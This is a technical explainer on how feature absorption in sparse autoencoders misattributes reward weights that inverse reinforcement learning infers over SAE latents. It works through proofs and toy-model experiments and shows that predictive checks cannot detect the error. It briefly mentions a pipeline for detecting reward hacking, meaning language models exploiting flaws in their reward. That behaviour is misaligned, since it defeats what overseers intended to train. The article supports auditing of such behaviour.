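# How feature absorption in sparse autoencoders distorts inferred reward weights

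## Reading a reward function through sparse-autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that expresses another network's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs mostly on language models, to find out which concepts a model represents as it processes text. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an older set of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour tends to maximise that reward. An investigator who wants to know what a trained system is optimising can combine the two, using IRL to infer a reward function and the SAE's concepts to express it. Each concept then has a numerical weight, which one would naturally interpret as the amount of reward the system attaches to that concept.

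Feature absorption, a defect of SAEs, makes this reading unreliable. The latent for a general concept does not activate on some of the cases it appears to cover, and a latent for a more specific concept activates instead. Reward for the general concept can then be attributed to the specific one.

### Activations as sums of concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, computes a vector of numbers called an activation for each token. Single neurons are poor units for interpreting a network. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a small language model in which one neuron is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

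The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. These directions in the model's own activations are called features. An activation is then roughly the sum of the features for the concepts present. Features may overlap slightly, and this overlap, called superposition, lets a model represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), who named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*, assume this account is correct and ask whether an SAE recovers the features even then.

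An SAE has two halves. For an activation $a$, the encoder computes a long vector $f$, most of whose entries are zero, and the decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat a$ of the activation:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $f_i$ belongs to one latent, whose encoder weights determine when and how strongly it fires. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix, written $d_i$ from here on, is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Absorption depends on the encoder and decoder weights being separate, which allows a latent to fire under a condition that does not match the direction it adds.

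Training must also keep the number of active latents small, because a dictionary with more directions than the activation has dimensions can reproduce the same activation in countless ways. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark covering more than 200 SAEs, give the standard loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second is the L1 measure of sparsity, the sum of the activation sizes, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers want a low L0, the number of latents that fire, but gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly, which a count does not, so they penalise L1 instead. Training also holds the decoder columns at a fixed length. Otherwise, shrinking every activation and stretching the columns to match would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.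 Instead of using the penalty, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. The L0 that researchers report for a finished SAE is an average over a dataset.

Sparsity is only a proxy for what researchers want from an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues note that an SAE of unlimited width could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1 and still explain nothing about the model. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the latents match the features.

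### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) poses IRL as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem tractable by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum,

$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s),$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a list of known quantities measured on the state $s$. The IRL literature calls these quantities features too, in a looser sense than the one above. In their driving example the list includes whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng remark that they drive competently and still could not state the weights with any confidence, which is the reason for inferring them.

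Linearity has a useful consequence. The value of a policy is the reward that it collects on average, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Since $w$ is constant, it comes out of the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, roughly how much of each quantity the policy tends to accumulate. If a learner's feature expectations lie within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, then its value lies within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for every weight vector of bounded size, including the true one. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm therefore tries to match the expert's feature expectations. It finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and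 repeats until the margin is small. The guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng state that the procedure need not recover the expert's reward.

Many different policies can produce the same feature expectations, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice by taking the probability distribution that matches the expert's feature counts and is otherwise as uncommitted as possible. Where actions have certain outcomes, that distribution gives a path $\zeta$ with feature counts $f_\zeta$ the probability

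$$P(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(w)},$$

where $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by $e$. Fitting is straightforward, because the gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature counts minus the counts that the current weights predict.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, describing each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They could express the learned weights as penalties in seconds. On withheld trips, the model's predicted route covered 78.8 percent of the distance actually driven, against 72.4 percent for a rule that picks the fastest route. This comparison tested the model's predictions, but the researchers had no independent check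 on the weights. The weights were easy to read because the researchers had chosen readable quantities.

The same exponential form carries over to language models, with a whole response in place of a path. If $\pi_0$ is a model before reward training and $\pi_E$ the model afterwards, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, write

$$\pi_E(\tau \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(\tau \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,\tau)/\beta\big)$$

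for a response $\tau$ to a prompt $x$, with $\beta$ setting how strongly training held the new model to the old one. A response becomes more likely than before to the extent that its reward is high for that prompt.

Sometimes the data are comparisons, in which a person or a model picks the better of two responses. The standard treatment is the Bradley-Terry model, which *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states as

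$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\beta\,(G(s) - G(s'))\big)},$$

where $G$ is the total reward of each option and $\beta$ now measures how consistently the chooser follows it. When the reward is linear, the difference $G(s) - G(s')$ is the weight vector applied to the difference in features, and fitting the weights amounts to a logistic regression. A concept that is equally present in both options has no effect on the choice, so such a pair carries no information about its weight.

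None of these methods determines a unique reward. Ziebart and colleagues call the recovery of exact weights an ill-posed problem and note that if every weight is zero, any behaviour is optimal. In the formula for language models, adding a bonus that depends only on the prompt changes $Z(x)$ but not the policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain indistinguishable under each kind of data, even with unlimited data. A classic case is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, for some function $\Phi$ of the state. This changes the reward at almost every step but never changes which policies are optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the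 same problem for agents that choose better actions more often but not always. No amount of observation can distinguish two rewards that lead such agents to identical choice probabilities.

The importance of this ambiguity depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues note that someone who only wants a good policy can accept any reward that produces one. An investigator who wants to interpret individual weights can tolerate much less ambiguity, because two rewards can lead to the same behaviour but support different explanations of it.

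### Latents as the vocabulary of a reward

A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, and for text it is not obvious which features to use. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied IRL to two small language models they had trained to avoid toxic output. They describe the features as typically "chosen by the practitioner" and want each one to have a clear human meaning, but in their experiments they fitted a linear reward to the model's hidden representation. The recovered rewards classified toxic text with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger. However, a coordinate of a hidden representation is no more likely than a neuron to have a single meaning, so an auditor can learn very little from its weight.

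An SAE's dictionary comes from the network's activations rather than the investigator's guesses, so it may include a concept that nobody thought to list. An unintended objective would likely involve such a concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted a dictionary of this kind from a one-layer transformer, and Anthropic's announcement of the paper reports that a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features. A language model can also label the latents. In the procedure that Karvonen and colleagues adopt, the model reads examples on which a latent fires, proposes a description, and uses it to predict which new passages will activate the latent. The accuracy of those predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

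There are two ways to attach reward to latents. One applies when the reward function is itself a network whose last step is linear, $R = w_{\text{head}} \cdot a + b_{\text{head}}$. Replacing the activation $a$ with its SAE reconstruction gives

$$\hat R = \sum_i \omega_i f_i + c, \qquad \omega_i = w_{\text{head}} \cdot d_i ,$$

where $c$ collects the constants. The number $\omega_i$ is a decoder-derived weight. Beigi and colleagues use this form in a pipeline for detecting reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. The other way is to treat the latent activations as the list $\phi$ and estimate their coefficients by regressing behaviour or preferences on them, which yields fitted weights.

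The weights depend on the dictionary as well as on the reward, so a different decomposition gives different weights for the same reward function. This ambiguity adds to the one in IRL and remains even when the reward of every response is known exactly. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which independently trained SAEs recovered inconsistent decompositions of the same activations.

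Reading $\omega_i$ as "the reward for concept C" assumes that latent $i$ fires whenever C is present and that its decoder direction represents only C. The labelling procedure is a poor check on both assumptions. A description based on passages where the latent fires gives little information about passages where C is present but the latent fails to fire, and a handful of random control passages will seldom include one of these. The procedure also does not examine the decoder direction.

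### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues define a hierarchy between two features by implication. One feature is the parent and the other the child if the parent is present every time the child is. Their standard example pairs the general feature "starts with S" with the specific feature "short": the word "short" always starts with S, while most words that start with S are not "short". An SAE with two latents to spend can represent the pair in either of these ways:

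| Solution | Latent | Fires on | Direction added by the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 1 | every word that starts with S | "starts with S" |
| Readable | 2 | "short" | "short" |
| Absorbed | 1 | words that start with S, except "short" | "starts with S" |
| Absorbed | 2 | "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |

Both solutions reconstruct the activation for "short" perfectly, but the absorbed one uses one active latent instead of two. A training objective that penalises active latents therefore favours the absorbed solution, as Chanin and colleagues prove for a simple hierarchy. In that solution, latent 2 is the absorbing latent. In real models, the parent's latent sometimes fires weakly on the child's cases, whereas under full absorption it would be silent. Karvonen and colleagues count this as partial absorption.

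*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses set notation to define absorption as a case where the parent's latent stays inactive on a part of the child concept that has nonzero probability. The definition doesn't require another latent to carry the parent's direction, so it also includes a latent that simply missed some inputs. For reward weights, that omitted condition is the important one, because whichever latent carries the parent's direction also carries the reward for the parent.

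Parent-child pairs are harder to identify among latents than among features. The common test, activation coverage, calls two latents parent and child if the first is active on nearly all the inputs that activate the second. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that unrelated latents can pass this test. One latent for words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", was faintly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent that fires on those two words passed as its child. Absorption causes the opposite error. In the table's absorbed solution, the "starts with S" latent is silent whenever the "short" latent fires, so their coverage is zero and an investigator who relied on the test would conclude that they are unrelated.

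Feature splitting also divides a general concept among several latents, but it does less harm. Bricken and colleagues first described how a concept with one latent in a small SAE gets several narrower ones in a larger SAE, as when "math" divides into "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin and colleagues found an SAE in which one latent fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Someone looking for the reward on "starts with L" would see two obviously related labels and could read the entries together. After absorption, however, the "starts with S" latent still looks like a complete detector, its gaps follow no evident rule, and the label "short" gives no indication that its latent also encodes the first letter.

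Zhang and colleagues note that their recent work uses "absorption" for a different phenomenon from the one Chanin and colleagues measured. They use it for a collapse in which apple, banana and pear lose their separate latents and a single fruit direction represents them all, so reward for apples would show up as reward for fruit. In absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it, the general concept's reward shows up on the specific one.

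Suppose training has rewarded a model for using words that start with S, with no separate reward for the word "short". On "stone" or "silver", the "starts with S" latent fires and its weight accounts for the reward. On "short", that latent is silent and the "short" latent fires instead, even though the model's activation still contains the "starts with S" direction and the reward still applies. The reward is then either attributed to the "short" latent or left unexplained. If it is attributed to "short", the reward weight is wrong, and the investigator infers a preference for that particular word instead of for words that start with S.

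## Proofs and synthetic experiments on why sparsity causes absorption

How often this error arises depends on how readily SAE training produces absorption. The cause of absorption is hard to study in a language model because nobody knows the true features to check the SAE's dictionary against. Researchers have therefore built artificial activations from features they chose, so they can compare those features with the ones an SAE learns.

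### The proof for one parent and one child

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the SAE loss for a parent feature $f_1$ and a child feature $f_2$, such as "starts with S" and "short". The features are orthogonal unit vectors, and an activation is the sum of the features present. It equals $f_1$ with probability $p_{10}$ and $f_1+f_2$ with probability $p_{11}$, and otherwise contains neither. It never equals $f_2$ alone, because the child implies the parent.

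The proof considers a family of SAEs that differ in one number, $\delta$, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). There are no biases, and the two relevant latents have these weights:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child's | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

When only the parent is present, its latent fires at 1, the child's latent stays silent, and the output is $f_1$. When both are present, the term $-\delta f_2$ in the encoder reduces the activation of the parent's latent to $1-\delta$. The child's latent fires at 1 and its decoder supplies the missing part:

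$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2 .$$

The $\delta$ terms cancel, so reconstruction is perfect at every degree of absorption. The expected L1 cost of the two latents, however, is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2-\delta),$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. If the child ever occurs, and the sparsity penalty is above zero, full absorption has the lowest loss in the family.

One detail needs checking. The child's decoder column has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which grows from 1 to 1.41, whereas SAE training normally holds every column at length 1. Part of the saving in the proof comes from this stretching of the decoder. With the column rescaled to length 1, the child's latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1, and the L1 cost of an input that contains the child becomes $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$:

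| $\delta$ | Parent's latent | Child's latent | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

The penalty still falls continuously as absorption increases, so the conclusion holds, but the reduction from full absorption is 0.59 per input instead of 1. The table also shows that L0 drops only when absorption is complete, while L1 falls with every small step towards it, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow.

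The proof ranks only the SAEs within one family. An SAE outside the family might do better than any in it, and training might never produce an SAE from the family. Chanin and colleagues therefore state their conclusion on the assumption that the SAE learns weights of this form. Experiments are needed to test that assumption.

### Training on four known features

For their main toy model, Chanin and colleagues placed four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present with probability 0.25 and features 1, 2 and 3 with probability 0.05 each, and all had magnitude 1 when present. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million activations, using an L1 penalty. This is about the easiest task an SAE can face, since the features are orthogonal and there is a latent for each.

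When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them in both its encoder and its decoder. The researchers then made one change, allowing feature 1 to occur only when feature 0 did, though it still appeared in 5 percent of activations. The new SAE showed absorption. Its latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and its latent for feature 1 added the sum of both directions. The SAE recovered features 2 and 3 as cleanly as before. In a repeat of this setup, the absorbing latent fired at 1.42 on inputs with both features, close to the $\sqrt{2}$ that the rescaled proof gives for full absorption.

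Only the nesting changed between the two runs, so the experiment is good evidence that nesting caused the absorption. It also rules out a shortage of latents and superposition as causes, since neither was present.

Absorption can occur without an L1 penalty too. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE, which instead keeps the largest activations across a batch, at an average of $k$ per input. They used twelve orthogonal features. The parent was present with probability 0.4, the child in 60 percent of the parent's cases, and each of the other ten with probability 0.15. With $k=2$, the SAE again absorbed the parent into the child's latent. An average input contains $0.4+0.24+1.5=2.14$ features, slightly more than the average of 2 latents the SAE can use. Full absorption requires one fewer latent on every input with the child, which lowers the average needed to 1.90, so the SAE can use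 the freed latents to reconstruct other features.

### Varying magnitudes and imperfect nesting

Features in a language model are unlikely to have the same strength every time. Chanin and colleagues let the magnitude of feature 0 vary around 1 and found partial absorption, in which the parent's latent fires weakly on the child's cases. In a separate run they held the magnitudes fixed and loosened the nesting, so that feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5 percent of its cases. The activations they report are:

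| Data | True parent | True child | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying magnitude | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Varying magnitude | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Varying magnitude | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 95 percent nesting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 95 percent nesting | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

These numbers fit the algebra of the proof. An activation of 1.27 corresponds to $\delta\approx0.78$, since $\sqrt{1+0.78^2}\approx1.27$. The child's latent therefore supplies 0.78 units of the parent direction whenever it fires, whatever the parent's strength, and the parent's latent adds the remaining 0.22 or 0.12. If the parent's strength is only 0.75, nothing remains to add and the parent's latent does not fire. Chanin and colleagues describe the weak firing as a correction for changes in the parent's strength, which an absorbing latent can't match on its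 own because it adds the two directions in a fixed ratio. A latent with a ReLU can add to the reconstruction but not subtract from it, which probably explains why $\delta$ settled below 1, at a value that the parent's strength seldom falls below.

With imperfect nesting, absorption was weaker still, at $\delta\approx0.32$. Absorption now causes reconstruction error, because when the child appears alone, its latent adds about 0.29 units of the absent parent. The sparsity penalty has to outweigh this error, so the strength of the penalty matters here, unlike in the strictly nested case. In a follow-up with the same 95 percent nesting, some of the same researchers raised the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02. On inputs with both features, the parent's latent still fired at 0.61 at the lower setting. At the higher setting it did not fire, and the child's latent fired at 1.40, indicating full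 absorption. This SAE represented a child without its parent as roughly half child and half parent.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption produces the same pattern in all these toy models. The parent's latent has a correct decoder direction but a gap in its encoder, and the absorbing latent has a correct encoder but a mixed decoder direction. An SAE whose encoder and decoder share one set of weights cannot represent that mismatch.

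The follow-up experiments tested this remedy, and the SAE with tied weights recovered all four features despite the nesting. It also recovered ten features packed into nine dimensions, with pairwise cosine similarities of about 0.1 or −0.1. An untied SAE still showed absorption in that setting. With tied weights, however, reconstruction error no longer fell to zero in the packed case. The researchers had not yet tried tied weights on a language model, where they expected the error to be higher too.

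There is also a limit that their data did not reach. Tied weights still allow both latents to rotate together, to the directions

$$\frac{f_1-\delta f_2}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{f_2+\delta f_1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}} .$$

These are orthogonal, and for $\delta$ between 0 and 1 they reconstruct every permitted input exactly. At $\delta=1$ their expected L1 penalty is $\sqrt2\,(p_{10}+p_{11})$, compared with $p_{10}+2p_{11}$ for the true features. The rotated pair therefore has the lower penalty once the child is present in more than about 41 percent of the parent's occurrences, and its parent latent again doesn't activate when the child is present. In the four-feature model, the child was present in only 20 percent of the parent's occurrences. Tying the weights thus removes absorption when the child is rare, but absorption could still occur when the child is present in a large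 share of the parent's occurrences.

### Causes other than sparsity

Reconstruction error can also mix a parent with its child. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies SAEs with fewer latents than features. When one latent must represent both parent and child, the squared error has a single minimum, at a direction between $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$, because reconstructing both features imperfectly gives a lower error than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other. The parent's latent then contains part of the child, whereas in absorption the child's latent contains the parent. For anti-correlated features, a stronger L1 penalty did not help, but an SAE with enough latents learned the true features. Having enough latents does not always prevent absorption, since the four-feature SAE had enough and still showed it.

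Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, attribute absorption to the difficulty of the optimisation. Their loss contains only reconstruction error, and sparsity comes from the activation function. They study partial minima, which are solutions that can't be improved by changing only the encoder or only the decoder, as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features. They prove that many solutions in which one latent responds to several features are partial minima with a loss above zero, so gradient descent can get stuck in them.

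A further theorem applies this to hierarchies. If an SAE can have one latent that responds to every breed of dog, it can also have one latent for Border Collies and another for all other breeds, which is the firing pattern of absorption. The theorem doesn't show how often training produces this pattern. It also covers only which latents fire, not whether the Border Collie latent's decoder includes the "dog" direction. That determines where the parent's reward goes, and the proof by Chanin and colleagues is more informative about it.

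### When a parent direction replaces its children

The collapse that Zhang and colleagues call "parent absorption" runs the other way: a shared parent direction takes the place of the children's latents. In their model, child $i$ has the direction $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the parent's direction and $r_i$ a detail that belongs to that child alone. All these directions are orthogonal and have length 1, and $\alpha$ sets how distinctive the children are. If a set $S$ of $k$ children is present, the activation is

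$$x = k\,v + \alpha\sum_{i\in S} r_i .$$

Zhang and colleagues charge a price $\lambda$ for each latent that fires and compare two dictionaries. A dictionary with one latent per child reconstructs $x$ perfectly and costs $\lambda k$. A dictionary that contains only $v$ fires a single latent and costs $\lambda$, plus a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$ because it loses every child's detail. The parent-only dictionary is at least as cheap when $\lambda + \alpha^2 k \le \lambda k$, that is, when

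$$\lambda \;\ge\; \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 with two children present and 0.33 with four, and it approaches 0.25 as the number grows.

This model has a threshold because merging destroys information, and the gain in sparsity has to outweigh that loss. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, no information is lost, so any positive penalty is enough. The formula has no finite value at $k=1$ because, with one child present, the parent-only dictionary does not improve sparsity and adds an error. A token cannot be "short" and "stone" at once, so this model does not predict a merge in the first-letter example, where Chanin and colleagues found absorption.

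To keep such claims apart, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three notions of absorption:

| Notion | Question it asks | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Does the dictionary contain a parent direction? | The threshold $\lambda_c$ |
| Per-sample firing | Does a child's latent fire when $k$ children are present? | Their preregistered test |
| Subset skipping | Does a latent fire on all cases of its concept? | The measurements of Chanin and colleagues |

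The threshold applies only to the structural notion of absorption. Zhang and colleagues expect Matryoshka training to lower the threshold for a merge, while other researchers report that it reduces absorption in the sense of subset skipping. These claims are compatible because they concern different notions of absorption. Zhang and colleagues attribute subset skipping to "$L_1$ hedging dynamics", but this is hard to reconcile with the BatchTopK toy model, where subset skipping occurred without an L1 penalty.

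Their synthetic check covered 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$, with 20,000 samples for each. In every combination, the point at which the parent-only dictionary had the lower loss on half of the samples with at least two children was within 5.3 percent of the formula's prediction. The check compared the two dictionaries' losses on each sample without training an SAE, so it mainly confirms that a formula for one value of $k$ still works when $k$ varies. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, the switch came within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 cases. All four misses involved families of 16 children, for which the dictionaries held a parent direction alongside directions for the children's details.

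They also looked for the effect in Pythia-160m, a small open language model, using published TopK SAEs and families of nouns from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by category. Before the main analysis, they preregistered a test that would measure how often the words in each family shared the same most active latent, and correlate this with an estimate of the family's threshold. A family with a low threshold should merge more easily, so they predicted a negative correlation and set $-0.6$ or lower as the standard for success. The correlation was $+0.41$, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $+0.13$ to $+0.62$, so the prediction failed. It failed again in a replication that included the larger Pythia-410m.

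Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the failure to family size, since any one latent is more likely to rank first by chance in a small family. Once they corrected for this, the correlation was close to zero, which removes the contradiction but provides no support. They then used 50 families to develop a different measure, which is how much more closely the SAE's decoder directions match the parent than they match the children on average. With family size held constant, its correlation with the estimated threshold was $-0.68$ at layer 6 and $-0.93$ at layer 11. They kept the procedure fixed and applied it to new families, 75 at layer 6 and 41 at layer 11, and obtained correlations of $-0.61$ and $-0.91$. Families with randomly substituted children did not reproduce these values.

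The results on new families are evidence that the decoder reflects something about the hierarchy, since the researchers could no longer adjust the measure. But they had chosen that measure after the original test failed, and it defines the parent direction differently at each layer. The signal was weaker at layer 9 and had not formed at layer 3. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their controls do not match word frequency, decoder vector length, depth in the hierarchy and similarity of wording all at once. An intervention at layer 6 was less specific to the parent direction than the correlations were. Adding the parent direction to the model's activations raised the score of the parent's category by 0.052, but adding a child's direction raised it by the same amount.

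### From a few features to hundreds

The toy models that show absorption most clearly have between four and twelve features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which a research agenda on superposition had specified in advance. It used 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. When no pairs were nested, about eight features were active at a time. Across settings, the share of features in nested parent-child pairs ranged from none to all. The SAEs had a ReLU and an L1 penalty. The agenda contains a proof that, for two nested features and an idealised encoder, the best possible dictionary merges the parent into the child's direction. The experiment measured how often trained SAEs merge features this way and how often they recover the true features.

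Across 200 trained SAEs, Plascencia found no merge and no full recovery. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their directions were far from the true features. In a typical setting, the median feature's best match had a cosine similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, below the 0.95 required for recovery. The share of latents that fired was 10 to 28 times the share of features present. Nesting had almost no effect, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. Doubling the training time in one setting did not change the outcome, nor did switching to a more common optimiser in a further 3,300 runs.

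The experiment counted a latent as a merge if its direction was within 0.05 of a combination of two features and had a cosine of at most 0.9 with each. Full absorption of orthogonal features would meet that definition, since the cosine is then 0.71, but absorption with $\delta$ below about 0.48 would not. Missing these weaker cases does little to explain why the prediction failed, because almost no latents were close to a single feature. Nested children were also 32 times rarer than other features, as Plascencia points out, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of nesting from the effect of rarity.

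Crowding and the type of SAE seem to explain much of the difference from the small models. Tang and colleagues put 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, and their TopK SAE recovered 85 percent of them, while their ReLU SAE recovered none by the same 0.95 standard. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a far more crowded space, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Three kinds of SAE there explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost no features, although a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two data regimes. Plascencia's result doesn't show that absorption is an artefact of small models, because SAEs trained on language models contain latents that track first letters closely, so training gets past this diffuse state for at least some features. The result does refute the stronger claim that nesting and an L1 penalty always produce absorption.

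Richer generators can produce data closer to real activations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for instance, lets experimenters control superposition, correlations, hierarchy and the spread of magnitudes within one model. The reduction in L1 penalty in the proof still occurs without the simplifying assumption that features are orthogonal. If parent and child have cosine similarity $c$, one latent can represent the pair with an L1 penalty of $\sqrt{2+2c}$ instead of 2. At $c=0.5$ the penalty is 1.73, a smaller reduction than with orthogonal features. The toy models also show that features that vary in strength lead to partial absorption.

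Strict nesting is harder to judge. The proof requires the model's parent feature to be active whenever the child feature is. The facts that "short" starts with S and that every dog is an animal don't guarantee this. For example, a language model processing "dog" in a recipe for hot dogs may not activate "animal" at all. Synthetic data can't show how often that happens in a particular model, or how strongly the two features vary when they occur together.

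## What absorption does to reward weights, derived step by step

If a parent and child are strictly nested and the child's latent has taken on the parent's direction, the effect on the reward weights can be derived algebraically from two published formulas. These are the encoder and decoder weights in Chanin and colleagues' proof about absorption, and the decoder-derived reward weight, $\omega_i = w_{\text{head}}\cdot d_i$, as Beigi and colleagues use it. Neither paper discusses both absorption and rewards, so the results below are deductions from the two formulas together, not experimental findings.

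### Where the parent's reward goes

Let $P$ equal 1 when the parent concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let $C$ do the same for the child. Write $f_P$ and $f_C$ for their directions, which were $f_1$ and $f_2$ in the proof. A linear reward head then gives these two concepts the reward

$$R = b_P P + b_C C, \qquad b_P = w_{\text{head}}\cdot f_P, \quad b_C = w_{\text{head}}\cdot f_C .$$

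In the running example, $b_P$ is the reward for any word that starts with S, and $b_C$ is the additional reward for "short", which can be negative. The formula holds even if the two directions overlap, because the head acts on each part of the activation separately.

Under absorption of degree $\delta$, the parent's latent keeps the decoder direction $f_P$ and the child's latent has $f_C + \delta f_P$. Taking the inner product of each with $w_{\text{head}}$ gives the weights:

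$$\omega_P = b_P, \qquad \omega_C = b_C + \delta\, b_P .$$

With full absorption, the child's weight is $b_P + b_C$, and the parent's latent is really a detector for "parent without child".

The parent's weight is still correct. The error is entirely in the child's weight, and its size depends on the parent's reward, not the child's. The children of a heavily rewarded concept therefore have the largest errors. Every child that has absorbed the same parent has this error, so if "short", "snake" and "sun" each have a fully absorbing latent, each appears to earn an extra $b_P$.

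These formulas use the stretched decoder column from the proof. If training holds the column at length 1, the child's weight becomes

$$\omega_C = \frac{b_C + \delta b_P}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}},$$

and the latent fires more strongly to compensate. With $b_P=1$, $b_C=0$ and full absorption, the weight is 0.71 and the activation is 1.41, so the latent still contributes a reward of 1. The weight alone understates what the latent contributes. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for interpreting reward models, notes that computing $w_{\text{head}}\cdot d_i$ requires no forward pass through the network. This is convenient, but it also means that the number contains no information about how strongly the latent fires.

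In one language-model SAE, Chanin and colleagues found that the "short" latent had about a fifth of the main latent's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction, but fired about five times as strongly on "short". If a reward head pointed along that direction, the "short" latent would have a much smaller weight than the main latent but add about as much reward. An investigator should therefore compare contributions, $\omega_i$ times the activation, rather than weights. Except where scale is the issue, the examples below keep the stretched column, so a fully absorbing latent fires at 1 and its weight equals its contribution.

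### Why predictive accuracy cannot reveal the error

The $\delta$ terms that cancelled in the reconstruction also cancel in the reward. When parent and child are both present, the two latents contribute

$$(1-\delta)\,b_P + (b_C + \delta b_P) = b_P + b_C .$$

This equals the true reward for every value of $\delta$. For any dictionary, the predicted reward is $w_{\text{head}}\cdot\hat a + b_{\text{head}}$, which depends on the latents only through the reconstruction $\hat a$. Two dictionaries that reconstruct every activation identically therefore predict identical rewards, even if they divide the activation into different concepts.

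The usual checks on an inferred reward all use this total. An investigator can correlate it with a known reward, count how often it picks the preferred response, or train a new policy on it and compare its behaviour with the original policy's. A clean dictionary and an absorbed one get the same score on each check. Held-out data does not distinguish them either, as long as the child never occurs without the parent in that data.

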